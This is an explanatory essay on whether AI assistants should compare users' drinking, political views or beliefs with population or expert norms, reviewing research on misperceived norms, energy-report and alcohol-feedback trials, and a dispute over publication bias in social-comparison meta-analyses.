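# Should AI assistants tell users how their views compare with the population?

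## What would it mean for an assistant to tell you where you stand?

Normative feedback tells people how their behaviour or views compare with those of a group. Electricity companies give it in home energy reports, which show a household's consumption alongside its neighbours'. Universities have used it with students who drink, and tax offices with people who pay late. AI assistants are programs that converse in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They could give this feedback during a chat, on almost any subject the user raises.

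An assistant could tell each of three imaginary users where they stand. One asks why they sleep badly and mentions having about 12 drinks a week. Another argues over several messages that voting should be compulsory, with a fine for people who don't vote. The last is planning a week of meals without genetically modified ingredients because they believe such food damages health. Most scientists who study the question reject that belief.

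Figures exist for the drinker. The American polling company Gallup (2026) telephoned about 1,200 adults between July 1 and July 19, 2026. *Americans' Drinking Remains at Record Low* (Saad, 2026) reported that 54% of US adults drink alcohol, and Gallup found that those who do averaged 3.2 drinks in the week before the survey. So an assistant could truthfully tell this user that they drink nearly four times as much as the average American drinker.

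It could also work out a rough rank. If 100 drinkers average 3.2 drinks each, they have 320 between them. If 27 of them had 12 drinks each, those 27 would have had 324, which is too many. So fewer than 27 in 100 can have reached 12, and at least 73% of drinkers had less than this user. If people who never drink are included, the user drank more than at least 85% of all adults. The true shares are almost certainly higher, because these minimums assume that all the other drinkers had nothing. The inputs are uncertain, though. Gallup gives a margin of error of 4 percentage points for the whole sample and 5 for the 701 drinkers in it, and the survey counts only the drinks people admitted to by telephone.

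If a sound national poll found that one in five adults supports compulsory voting, the assistant could tell a user who wants it that about that share of adults agrees with them. A user who avoids genetically modified food could get two quite different comparisons, because their view might be common among the public but very rare among scientists.

### Norms, groups and positions

Psychologists use the word "norm" for two things. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do or think. For example, most American adults have fewer than 12 drinks a week. An injunctive norm is what most people in the group approve or disapprove of. In a town where most people litter and most disapprove of littering, the two norms conflict.

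Gallup's figures on drinking are descriptive. Even its finding that 13% of Americans say they sometimes drink too much, a new low, is descriptive, because respondents were judging their own drinking. To establish an injunctive norm, a pollster would have to ask people what they think of someone else having 12 drinks.

The share of adults who favour compulsory voting is a descriptive norm, because it is a fact about what people think. It's easy to confuse with an injunctive norm because the poll measures approval, but only approval of a policy. The injunctive norm would be whether most people think badly of someone who argues for compulsory voting, and 80% of adults could disagree with that person while hardly any of them mind.

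The reference group is the set of people the user is compared with, and the choice of group can change the message a great deal. Gallup's 2026 figures imply an average of about 1.7 drinks a week across all adults, including non-drinkers, so a user who has 12 drinks a week has about seven times the average. Twelve is nearly four times the average among drinkers alone. In 2025, Gallup's average for people who had had at least one drink in the past week was 4.9, and 12 is about two and a half times that.

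Relative position is where a person falls in the group's distribution, for example "higher than 85% of adults". You can't work it out from a multiple of the average. If a few people in a group drink very heavily, someone who drinks twice the average could still be far from the top.

### Choices inside a comparison

Telling a user how their drinking compares with the group's is a comparison of two amounts, and a difference doesn't mean anyone is mistaken. But learning that most people disagree with their opinion raises the question of who is right. Much of the research on normative feedback concerns behaviour such as drinking and electricity use, and its findings may not apply to political views.

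It also matters whether the user asked for the comparison. The drinker asked about sleep, so an assistant that told them how their drinking compares with other people's might seem to be remarking on their character. If they had also asked "is that a lot?", the same sentence would answer their question.

An assistant also has to choose whether to compare a user's views with the public's or with experts'. On genetically modified food, scientists have evidence about health that most of the public has never looked at, so agreement among scientists is a different kind of information from agreement among the public. On compulsory voting, political scientists can estimate how a fine affects turnout, but they have no special authority on whether a state should punish people for not voting.

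Finally, the assistant can give a single figure or the full distribution. Suppose the poll on compulsory voting found 20% in favour, 45% against and 35% with no opinion. "Only one in five adults agrees with you" and "fewer than half of adults are against you" would both be true, but a user who heard only one of them would get a one-sided picture. Averages cause similar trouble. All drinkers in the 2025 survey averaged 2.8 drinks a week, while those who had drunk anything that week averaged 4.9. Together, these figures imply that only about 57% of drinkers (2.8 divided by 4.9) had a drink that week and the rest had none, so "the average drinker has 2.8 drinks a week" describes neither group well.

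### The comparisons ChatGPT has already made

In December 2025 OpenAI released "Your Year with ChatGPT", a personal summary of each user's chats in 2025, modelled on Spotify's yearly listening summary. OpenAI's question-and-answer page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, says the feature was available to people with certain consumer accounts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. Users also needed to have turned on two settings that let ChatGPT draw on saved memories and past chats, and to have chatted more than a minimum amount.

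ChatGPT's year-end recap included rankings against other users, though much of it was about the user alone: a poem, a list of their big themes, a picture, a joke award and a prediction for the coming year. Android Authority's *Not going to lie, ChatGPT's new year end recap made me feel* (2025) reports that its writer was in the top 1% of users by messages sent. The newsletter essay *Ask Anything* says its writer was in the top 0.1% by activity. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's attempt at Spotify Wrapped is more embarrassing than any song list* says its reviewer sent more than 8,000 messages that year and was apparently among the first 0.7% of people ever to use ChatGPT.

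The reference group in each case was other ChatGPT users. OpenAI did not define that group on its page. It might be everyone who has ever had an account, everyone active in 2025, or only those who qualified for the recap, and the top 1% would be different people in each case. The Android Authority writer would rank higher still among adults in general, many of whom don't use ChatGPT at all, but might be typical among technology journalists.

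The recap also sorted users into "archetypes" by how they used the product. *Ask Anything* was written by a Strategist, who learned that Strategists make up about 3.6% of users. To find the shares of the other types, the author asked friends and searched Reddit, and pieced together figures for nine types, which range from 23% for Navigator to 1% for Scholar and add up to 96%.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that ChatGPT called anyone's use excessive. TechRadar's reviewer thought the whole thing leaned more towards describing personality than ranking. Yet the Android Authority writer felt "sufficiently ashamed" to keep the number of messages private, and thought they ought to get outside more. They were already worried about their use when they saw the figure, having tried for some weeks to cut down on AI, and one journalist's half-joking reaction is weak evidence about users in general.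 Still, the writer clearly read disapproval into a purely descriptive fact.

These users asked for a recap, but probably few of them were asking to be ranked. A button appeared on the home screen, users could also request the recap by name, and OpenAI stresses that it never opened on its own. All the reported comparisons concerned how people used ChatGPT, and none concerned their beliefs.

### How a chat differs from a letter

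An electricity company knows how much power a household used because it reads the meter, and OpenAI could similarly count messages for the recap. In an ordinary chat, the assistant has to work from what the user types. The 12 drinks might describe a normal week or a week on holiday. The user who argues for compulsory voting might be preparing for a debate in which somebody else assigned the sides.

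Memory of earlier chats may help a little. OpenAI says ChatGPT can carry a user's preferences, interests and goals from one chat to another, but that the company trains it not to remember sensitive details, such as those about health, unless the user explicitly asks. ChatGPT could have only one passing remark from which to judge how much a user drinks.

People do bring health matters to AI assistants. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of volunteers in the United States shared with researchers from July 2025 to June 2026. One in ten was mainly about health and medicine, more than for any other subject, and the share peaked at about one in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning. A utility decides when to send its reports, but the user decides when to start a chat about bad sleep and alcohol, which may well be before dawn after a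 bad night.

The user can also challenge the comparison. Someone who hears that they drink more than 85% of adults may object that nearly half of those adults don't drink at all. Unlike a letter, the assistant can then redo the comparison among drinkers only and give the user a better figure. But the same ability would let an assistant answer every objection with a new statistic until the user gave up. The recap also allowed some of this back-and-forth. Android Authority notes that users could ask it questions, and it stayed in their chat history as a conversation.

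People also settle the wording of a letter in advance. Software adds each household's figures to a template that someone can check before any letters go out. An assistant writes each reply anew. ChatGPT generated most of the recap only when the user opened it, and its contents could vary from person to person. In an ordinary chat, the user is the first person to see how the assistant has worded the comparison.

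Assistants also operate on a larger scale than utilities, which write to many households but about one subject and in one region. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and they talk to it about all kinds of subjects. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, notes that Claude talks with a large number of people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. One outcome Anthropic wants to avoid is a "homogenization of views".

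Anthropic therefore treats Claude's replies as more like policies than individual choices, and suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Among 1,000 people who, like the drinker, mention bad sleep and 12 drinks a week, some will have cut down from 30 and be proud of it. Some will assume that everyone drinks about that much. A few will be taking medicine that doesn't mix with alcohol, and one or two will be novelists asking about a character. The assistant often can't tell which of them it is answering, and its policy on making comparisons will apply to all of them.

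An assistant can inform, press or manipulate a user with the same true sentence about 12 drinks, depending on how and when it says it, and to whom. It informs the user if they come away with a more accurate idea of the group and their own place in it, and are left to decide what to make of that. It presses them if it makes differing from the group so uncomfortable that they feel pushed to move closer to it, whether or not they should. It manipulates them if it changes what they think or do by bypassing their judgment, for instance by picking a reference group to make them look odd.

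## How wrong are people about what others think and do?

A comparison can only inform someone who didn't already know it. If the user who wants compulsory voting already knows that one in five adults agrees with them, telling them so adds nothing except perhaps some pressure. The case for comparisons therefore depends on what people guess about the group before they hear the figure, and on many subjects they guess poorly.

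The broadest evidence comes from *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022), a meta-analysis that pools results from 81 papers, mainly in economics, on what people believe about the opinions, characteristics or actions of others. The papers cover 434 separate beliefs, on subjects from the number of immigrants in a country to hand-washing among students, and include just over a million observations.

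Some of the guesses were percentages and others were sums of money, so Bursztyn and Yang counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. The standard deviation measures the spread of a set of figures. If it were 20 percentage points and the true figure were 60%, any guess from 50% to 70% would count as correct. Even with that leeway, only 20% of the beliefs were guessed correctly by more than half of respondents, and more than 30% were guessed wrongly by over three-quarters.

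These figures may overstate how wrong people are. Bursztyn and Yang concede that journals may favour papers that find misperceptions. Also, studies of opinions or private behaviour usually compare people's guesses with what others say about themselves, so if the subject is embarrassing, a guess can be more accurate than the survey. Someone who thinks Americans drink more than Gallup's respondents admitted to by telephone could well be right.

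### How the guesses go wrong

Bursztyn and Yang found errors across politics, economics and social life. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain them, because studies that paid people for accurate answers found about as much error as studies that didn't.

Most of these errors also lean in one direction, whereas random mistakes would fall evenly on both sides of the truth. In Europe, three times as many people overestimate the share of immigrants as underestimate it. In the United States, the ratio is more than 11 to one.

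People describe their own group more accurately than they describe other groups. Democrats, for example, were 42% more likely than Republicans to estimate correctly how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. The evidence for this pattern comes from only eight papers, five of which are about the two American parties.

People's guesses about others also tend to resemble their own views and habits. In one study, students' giving to a charitable fund had a correlation of 0.38 with the share of other students they believed had given (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But people tend to assume that rival groups are the opposite of themselves.

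### Where the errors come from

One likely cause is projection, in which people use their own view as a guide to everyone else's. If that happens with compulsory voting, the user who favours it will probably guess that support is well above one in five. But simple projection can't explain why people see their opponents as opposites. People may also adopt a view because they believe it is popular.

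Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. It can sustain itself because people who expect disapproval keep quiet, and everyone else takes their silence as a sign that few people share the view. In 1968, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation.

*What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes a recurring finding that a tiny, very active minority produces the vast majority of political content online while most users look on. Readers can easily assume that this minority is typical. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans on average thought 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. Most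 harmful content comes from groups that make up 3% to 7% of users.

Hearing one person repeat an opinion can also make it seem more common. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments on this. In the first, 177 students read comments about preserving open land, supposedly from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners. Some read one favourable comment, some read three from the same man, and some read one from each of three men. They then estimated the share of the state's homeowners in favour. The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three from the same man and 72% after three from different men.

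So one man repeating himself raised the estimate by about 60% as much as three men agreeing. Weaver and colleagues give a figure of 90% across their studies, but they appear to divide one estimate by the other (66 is about 91% of 72) without first subtracting the 57% that people guessed after a single comment.

Estimated support in the party rose from 38% to 44% even when the researchers printed the same party member's email three times on a page, as if the software had duplicated it. They suggest that repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and people take familiarity as a sign that it is common.

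Knowing the group kept people from mistaking repetition for popularity, but only briefly. Harvard students who read one person's repeated plea for a more moderate line on abortion raised their estimate of support from 43% to 63% when the party was a fictitious Belgian one. Repetition made no significant difference when it was the Republican Party, whose position they knew. But among Princeton students judging opinion on their own campus, the effect appeared after they had spent about five minutes reading something else. An assistant that keeps restating an opinion during a long chat might also make it seem more popular, although Weaver and colleagues tested only written comments from people.

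### A correction that worked

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for pluralistic ignorance among young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. In October 2017 they brought 500 men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the 29 others. They answered anonymously on their phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many others in the session had said yes, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

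Of the men, 87% agreed. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men charts of how the men in their session had answered. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Of the men who saw the charts, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of those who didn't. The increase came from men who had guessed too low, whose sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5%. Among the others, sign-ups fell from 30.9% to 28.2%, which could easily be due to chance. You would expect this pattern if the charts worked by correcting a mistake, but the difference between the charts' effects on these two groups was not statistically significant.

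Three to five months later, 381 of the men answered questions by telephone. Among those who had seen the charts, 16.2% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% in the other group. They were also more likely to say their wives had interviewed for a job (5.8% compared with 1.1%). Employment outside the home was 9.4% in the group that had seen the charts and 7.4% in the other, a difference too small to rule out chance. All of these figures depend on husbands' reports. The correction had partly lasted, as men who had seen the charts guessed that 57% of their neighbours supported women working outside the home, while the others guessed 44%.

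Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask the men for their own opinions a second time, but most already supported women working, so those opinions had little room to change. The likelier explanation is that the men had expected their neighbours to disapprove and now expected less disapproval.

Bursztyn and colleagues measured an injunctive norm: the men had misjudged what others approved of. The descriptive norm, or what others actually did, was very different. In a national survey in early 2018, 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home, but only 4% had a wife who did. An assistant that reported only the 4% would have been accurate, but it would probably have strengthened a Saudi husband's mistaken belief that other men disapproved.

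Support for the general principle also doesn't establish people's views on every related question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The survey largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. An assistant shouldn't quote the 87% as if it covered those questions too.

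### Most corrections do less

Bursztyn and Yang's meta-analysis found that telling people what others think or do usually improves their guesses. Beliefs moved in the intended direction in every paper but one. Among the studies that allowed a comparison with the truth, beliefs moved at least halfway to it in about 40% and overshot it in none. Stories and direct experience seemed to work better than statistics, but only six studies used them, and those studies differed from the rest in other ways.

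Behaviour was harder to change. Bursztyn and Yang compared studies by their persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of people who did something because of the message, out of those who would not otherwise have done it. The message raised Saudi sign-ups by 8.5 percentage points, and 76.5% of people would not otherwise have signed up, so the persuasion rate was about 11%. About a third of the studies had rates above 10%, and nearly all of those measured behaviour immediately. Many studies that measured it later found little or no change, so the Saudi follow-up is unusual.

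Corrections about political opponents have had especially mixed results. Researchers hoped that Democrats and Republicans would become less hostile if they learned how few of their opponents support political violence or breaking democratic rules. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) describes one comparison of many approaches in which corrections were among the few that reduced support for violence and undemocratic practices. In other studies, corrections reduced only animosity, or had no effect on support for undemocratic practices.

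*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to doubt that correcting people's beliefs about the other party reduces hostility. First, those beliefs were very unstable in a panel of 9,810 Americans. According to the journal's summary, *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), the same person's answers often moved by 16 to 23 percentage points between surveys, while hostility stayed fairly steady. Beliefs that change this much are unlikely to sustain the hostility. Second, the researchers pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found only weak evidence that corrections work. Third, in experiments with 2,846 people, they changed participants' beliefs about their opponents and found no consistent effect on animosity or on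 support for violence or undemocratic practices.

That was a disappointment for researchers trying to protect democracy. But an assistant meant only to inform succeeds if it corrects what the user believes about other people, whether or not the user's own view changes. By that standard, the corrections in these experiments worked, because a Republican who learns what Democrats really think is better informed even if he still dislikes them.

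This instability is also a problem for an assistant that informs users. Dias and colleagues think that for many people, ordinary fluctuation would outweigh a correction within a month. The Saudi men's beliefs held up better, perhaps because they concerned neighbours and a household decision, whereas few people need an accurate picture of the other political party in daily life.

People may also accept a wrong figure as easily as a right one. Some participants saw false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought, and they changed their beliefs to match. A user might likewise believe a figure that an assistant had made up.

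### Climate change and a conversation with a chatbot

Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries for *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*. In every country, people underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who think that humans are at least partly causing climate change. The gap was smallest in Indonesia (7.5 percentage points) and largest in Brazil (20.8). The true shares, from a survey two years earlier, ranged from 71% to 88%.

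Some of this error may come from a general habit of guessing too low for large shares and too high for small ones, although Bursztyn and Yang found no clear sign of that habit across the beliefs they reviewed. The measured error also depends on the answer categories. In China, people overestimated the share who think humans are mainly responsible by 17 points and underestimated the share who think humans are partly responsible by 29 points.

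Geiger and colleagues reminded all participants of their own estimate of public opinion and told half of them the real figure. Among people who already believed in human-caused climate change, learning the real figure made at most a very slight difference to their willingness to voice that opinion to strangers, and no difference to their willingness to change how they live or their support for government action. This main experiment didn't ask participants to estimate public opinion again, so it can't distinguish people who took in the figure but didn't change from people who never took it in. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports a small rise in support for climate policy after a similar correction, but only in countries with looser social norms, and the difference between looser and stricter countries was not robust.

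Most of these corrections were brief, fixed messages. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tried conversation instead. In one of their five studies, 500 Democrats and Republicans estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. They then talked for ten minutes with a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that played such a person, and estimated again. Their accuracy improved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Democrats, who had started with the larger error, improved more. They had thought that the average Republican, who is moderately in favour of green products, was against them. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from answering the same questions twice.

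Participants also felt warmer towards the other party afterwards, but in a later study with a control group, most of this effect faded within a week.

The chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented. On the five-point scale, the Republican chatbot scored 3.1, while real Republicans averaged 3.7. It still helped Democrats, because their guesses were further off. But it could have made a user's picture worse if that picture was already accurate. An assistant that quoted the real average would have avoided that risk.

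## Does being compared with others change behaviour, and does it leave people better off?

Most of the corrections described so far gave people information only about the group. Normative feedback also gives them their own figure, and energy companies have tested it on hundreds of thousands of households.

Their usual tool is the home energy report, a letter that the American company Opower produced for utilities to send to customers. By mid-2015, Opower worked with 95 utilities in nine countries, and its reports went to 15 million households. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, describe a report printed on both sides of a single sheet. A bar chart on the front compares the household's recent use with the average for about 100 nearby homes of similar size, and with the level that only the most efficient fifth of those homes stay below. A household gets one smiley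 face for using less than the average and two for using less than the efficient level. The back gives energy-saving tips, such as sealing draughty windows.

The chart shows how much gas the neighbours use, which is a descriptive norm, and the faces add a judgement of the household's own use, which is an injunctive norm. In the sample that Allcott and Kessler reproduce, the household used 27 therms of gas in a month, while its neighbours averaged 28 and the efficient ones averaged 19. The headline is that the household used 42% more than its efficient neighbours, even though it used slightly less than average.

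### What the letters did to energy use

Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, analysed randomised trials, covering 600,000 American households, of reports that compared a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. The average programme cut electricity use by 2.0%, about as much as a short-run price rise of 11% to 20% would. Households in the top tenth for previous electricity use cut their use by 6.3%, and those in the bottom tenth cut theirs by 0.3%. Other comparisons have made light users consume more (the boomerang effect), but in these trials even the lightest users didn't increase their use on average.

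Heavy users may have reacted more because the letter showed them doing badly. But they also had more to switch off, so the pattern doesn't prove that the comparison caused their larger reaction. Allcott found that the approval ratings didn't significantly affect whether fairly light users increased their consumption.

Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed 234,000 households at three utilities for four to five years. One utility's meters recorded electricity use daily, so the researchers could measure the response to each letter. Within a week or two of the first letter, households were using 0.3 to 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day less, equivalent to turning off six 60-watt bulbs for an hour. Households that received a letter every three months had lost about half of that saving two months later, but the next letter revived it. After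 the fourth letter, the immediate response to each new one was less than a fifth as large as before, though the overall saving persisted.

After about two years, the letters stopped for a randomly chosen group of households, whose savings then faded by only 10% to 20% a year. Savings over the whole period were $100 to $149 per household, compared with the $41 to $63 expected if savings had ended with the letters, as regulators had generally assumed. In the third to fifth years, households that still received letters saved 50% to 60% more than those whose letters had stopped.

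Allcott and Rogers think that repeated letters gave people time to form habits and buy more efficient equipment. The households joined more of the utilities' efficiency schemes, but this explained only a small part of the saving. A single remark in a chat is more like the first letter alone, so any change it causes might fade within months. An assistant could repeat the remark, but the user might well find that tiresome.

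The letters also contained tips and information about the household's own past use, and the control households got no letter, so these trials can't show how much of the 2% came from the comparison with neighbours.

### Feedback for students who drink

Personalised feedback on student drinking usually starts with a questionnaire that asks students how much they drink and how much they think a typical student drinks. A website or a counsellor then shows them their own figure, their guess and the average from a survey of students. Many versions also show how the student ranks against others. A student who has 12 drinks a week and guessed that a typical student has 10 might learn that the real average is five, and that they drink more than 85% of students.

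The theory is that students tend to overestimate how much their peers drink, and some drink more as a result. If so, correcting their overestimates should lead those students to drink less.

Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues (2015) reviewed the trials in a Cochrane systematic review, *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students*. Four months or more after students received the information, it had only small effects on binge drinking, the amount they drank and their peak blood alcohol. How they received it made no difference on these measures. Some effects were statistically significant, but the reviewers thought them too small to matter for policy or practice and concluded that there were "no substantive meaningful benefits". The effects also didn't appear on every measure, and bias in the studies might explain them.

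That conclusion is about how much students drink. A student could finish the exercise with a much better idea of what other students drink and still drink as much as before.

### 79 trials and a dispute

In 2025, two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same trials. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials examining social comparison* (Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues, 2025) pooled 79 trials with 1,356,521 participants. They covered energy and water use, health, performance at work or in education, and participation in services.

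In 37 analyses, researchers measured the control group's behaviour but gave it nothing. Comparison with others improved behaviour by 0.17 standard deviations relative to these groups. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person who received a comparison did better than about 57% of those who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. In another 42 analyses, the control group received something else, most often feedback on only their own behaviour. Comparison improved behaviour by 0.23 standard deviations relative to those groups.

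Comparisons did better against a rival treatment than against no treatment, perhaps because the two sets of trials had different aims. Most trials with an untreated control group tried to reduce something, such as electricity use, while most of those with a rival treatment tried to increase something, such as exercise, which appeared to be easier. The trials with a rival treatment also showed signs of publication bias, and a standard correction reduced their estimated effect from 0.23 to 0.15.

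Some trials measured behaviour again, on average about six months after the intervention. In the 13 with untreated control groups, the effect was 0.10, smaller than at first, and the five of these that concerned health found essentially none (0.02). In the six where the control group received something else, the effect was 0.24, about the same as before, but with so few trials the true figure could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.45.

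Comparison was the main component in 71 of the 79 trials, but only 14 tested it alone. The other eight trials added a comparison to a package of other measures. Adding it improved results by 0.22, but the margin of error ran from -0.02 to 0.47, so this might have been chance. The comparison's own contribution is therefore as uncertain here as in the energy letters.

Hoppen and colleagues included only peer-reviewed research and said they didn't know how far publication bias had affected their results. In 66 of the trials, they had some concern that researchers had chosen which results to report, mainly because few had published an analysis plan in advance. Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, gave no sign of publication bias in the trials with untreated control groups.

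Bartoš and colleagues adjusted the same data differently in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals Evidence Against Social Comparison*. They report that the effect "disappears entirely", with moderate evidence against any effect. For the 37 trials with untreated control groups, Bartoš and Schimmack (2025) give an adjusted average of -0.008 in *Z-Curve Plot*, with a plausible range from -0.174 to 0.059. They calculate that the data are about six times as likely if the true average is zero as they would be if it weren't.

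### How the adjustment works

If researchers ran 100 small trials of a letter that does nothing, about 50 would show a slight improvement and 50 a slight worsening, by luck. If journals published all the improvements but only 10 of the others, anyone who averaged the 60 published trials would conclude that the letter works.

Statisticians can still detect the missing trials. If you divide each result by its margin of uncertainty and plot them all from worst to best, the number of results should rise and fall smoothly when none are missing. In this example, it would jump at zero, with few results just below and many just above. From the size of the jump, a statistician can estimate how many trials are missing and what the average would have been with them included. If researchers had instead hidden results that weren't statistically significant, the jump would come at the threshold for significance.

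Another kind of adjustment uses the size of the studies. If effects are larger in small studies than in large ones, the statistician extends the trend to estimate the effect in an extremely large study.

Bartoš and Schimmack used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which combines many models, with and without a real effect and with and without publication bias. The models that best predict the published results get the most weight in the final estimate.

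They also tested the method by simulating 300 studies of an effect whose true size was 0.30, then randomly removing about half of those that were negative or not statistically significant. The remaining 182 studies averaged 0.36, which the method corrected to 0.31. Egger's test did not detect that studies were missing.

Negative results were suspiciously rare in Hoppen and colleagues' data. Models that allowed for publication bias predicted the data 440 times better than models that didn't. Egger's test checks whether a study's size is related to its result, so it can miss publication bias that mostly removes negative results.

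But the estimate of -0.008 is much less certain than its three decimal places suggest. It depends a good deal on which models are combined. Two simpler adjustments that Bartoš and Schimmack tried fitted the data about as well as no adjustment, or worse. Even the combined method didn't fully explain a cluster of results close to statistical significance, which may mean that some researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were publishable.

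Hoppen and colleagues responded in *On the role of different publication bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis*. They agree that publication bias can seriously inflate pooled effects, but they dispute that Bartoš and colleagues' method is better than their own and object to how Bartoš and colleagues applied it. With so few negative results in the data, the true average is probably below 0.17, but it is much less clear that it is zero.

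### Small health studies and large energy trials

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) pooled 89 health studies with 85,759 participants. Many of the messages told recipients what most people do but didn't give them their own figure. The average effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for publication bias. They concluded that social norms messages don't improve health behaviour.

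Ten of the studies were about alcohol. One found a very large effect of 0.99, another found 0.26, and the other eight ranged from -0.10 to 0.08. Most of the 89 studies didn't measure whether the message had changed what people believed about others, and neither did Geiger and colleagues' main experiment on climate opinion.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues used the same method of adjustment as Bartoš and colleagues. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026), which Bartoš co-authored, also used it. If the method removes too much, all three results are wrong in the same direction.

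Hardaker and colleagues re-analysed 144 estimates of how much messages and similar measures that didn't involve payments or rules led people to behave in greener ways. Before any adjustment, the average improvement was 0.34 standard deviations in studies with fewer than 100 people per group and 0.03 in those with more than 500. Publication bias could produce this pattern, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. But small studies may also test more intensive measures on more motivated people. The average effect was 0.28 in studies of volunteers, compared with 0.04 in studies of people who hadn't signed up.

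The adjustment reduced the average for social comparison from 0.08 to 0.01. When Hardaker and colleagues left out the models that rely on study size, the evidence on all the measures together became inconclusive, but the evidence on social comparison still moderately favoured no effect.

The energy letters' 2% saving is compatible with these results. Households in Allcott and Rogers's trials used about 30 kilowatt-hours a day, with a standard deviation of about 15, so a 2% cut is 0.6 kilowatt-hours, or 0.04 standard deviations. That is less than a quarter of Hoppen and colleagues' 0.17 and within the range that Bartoš and Schimmack consider plausible.

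It takes about 20,000 people to reliably detect an effect of 0.04. A study with 100 people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. Each of the three utility trials in Allcott and Rogers had more than 70,000 households and took its results from meters. A trial of that size is probably also harder to leave unpublished than a small study of students.

So comparison letters can save a little electricity even if the average comparison has almost no effect on behaviour. A 2% saving across millions of homes is valuable to a utility, but a person who has 12 drinks a week and cuts down by 2% would have only about one drink fewer a month.

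### What the letters are worth to the people who get them

Hoppen and colleagues left out trials that measured only thoughts or feelings, so their averages don't show whether anyone was better off. A change in behaviour doesn't show this either, because the same change can leave one person better off and another worse off. For example, two households might each save $10 on gas after a letter comparing their use with other households'. If one had been heating an empty room without realising it, it is better off by nearly the full $10. If the other turned the heating down out of embarrassment and lost warmth worth $12 to it, it is worse off by $2, and may still feel guilty about the gas it uses.

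Allcott and Kessler tried to measure the whole effect by finding out what people would pay for more letters. They worked with a utility in upstate New York, where about 10,000 households received up to four letters in the winter of 2014–15. They then surveyed those households by post and telephone, offering seven choices between cheques of different sizes, with or without four more letters.

Someone who preferred four more letters and a $9 cheque to a $10 cheque alone valued the letters at $1 or more. Someone who preferred a $9 cheque alone to the letters and a $10 cheque gave up $1 to avoid them. A lottery picked one of each respondent's seven choices, and the utility sent what they had chosen in it, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

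On average, households would pay just under $3 for another winter of letters, but 34% preferred not to get them even for free. About 6% of respondents chose a $1 cheque without the letters over a $10 cheque with them, giving up $9 to avoid four letters.

By September 2015, only 16 households had asked the utility to stop the letters. In Allcott and Rogers's trials, about 2% opted out. Evidently, many people who would rather not receive a comparison don't bother to stop it. If a company judged an assistant's comparisons by how many users switched them off, it could miss most of the people who disliked them.

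The usual evaluation of an energy programme compares the value of the energy saved with the cost of running the programme. It leaves out the money households spend on insulation, their time, their lost comfort and any guilt they feel. Allcott and Kessler found that people would pay only about 54% of what the letters would save them on their bills, which implies that these omitted burdens offset the other 46%.

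After counting those costs, the expense of the letters and the benefits of lower pollution, they found that the second winter of letters produced a net gain of $0.49 per household, about a sixth of what the usual method would have shown. In the 2019 journal version, Allcott and Kessler estimated that the usual method might overstate the gains from home energy reports by $620 million overall. They also calculated that sending letters only to the households likely to benefit most would double the gains.

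These figures are reliable only if people know what the letters do for them. Someone might pay to avoid a letter that would have saved them money, or pay for one that only made them anxious. The study also measured the value of the whole letter, including the tips, so it can't show what the comparison alone is worth.

### Learning your rank

Research on income gives more direct evidence of how comparison affects well-being. In 2001, Norwegian tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could look up what their neighbours and colleagues earned. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, the economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people widened by 29% afterwards, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

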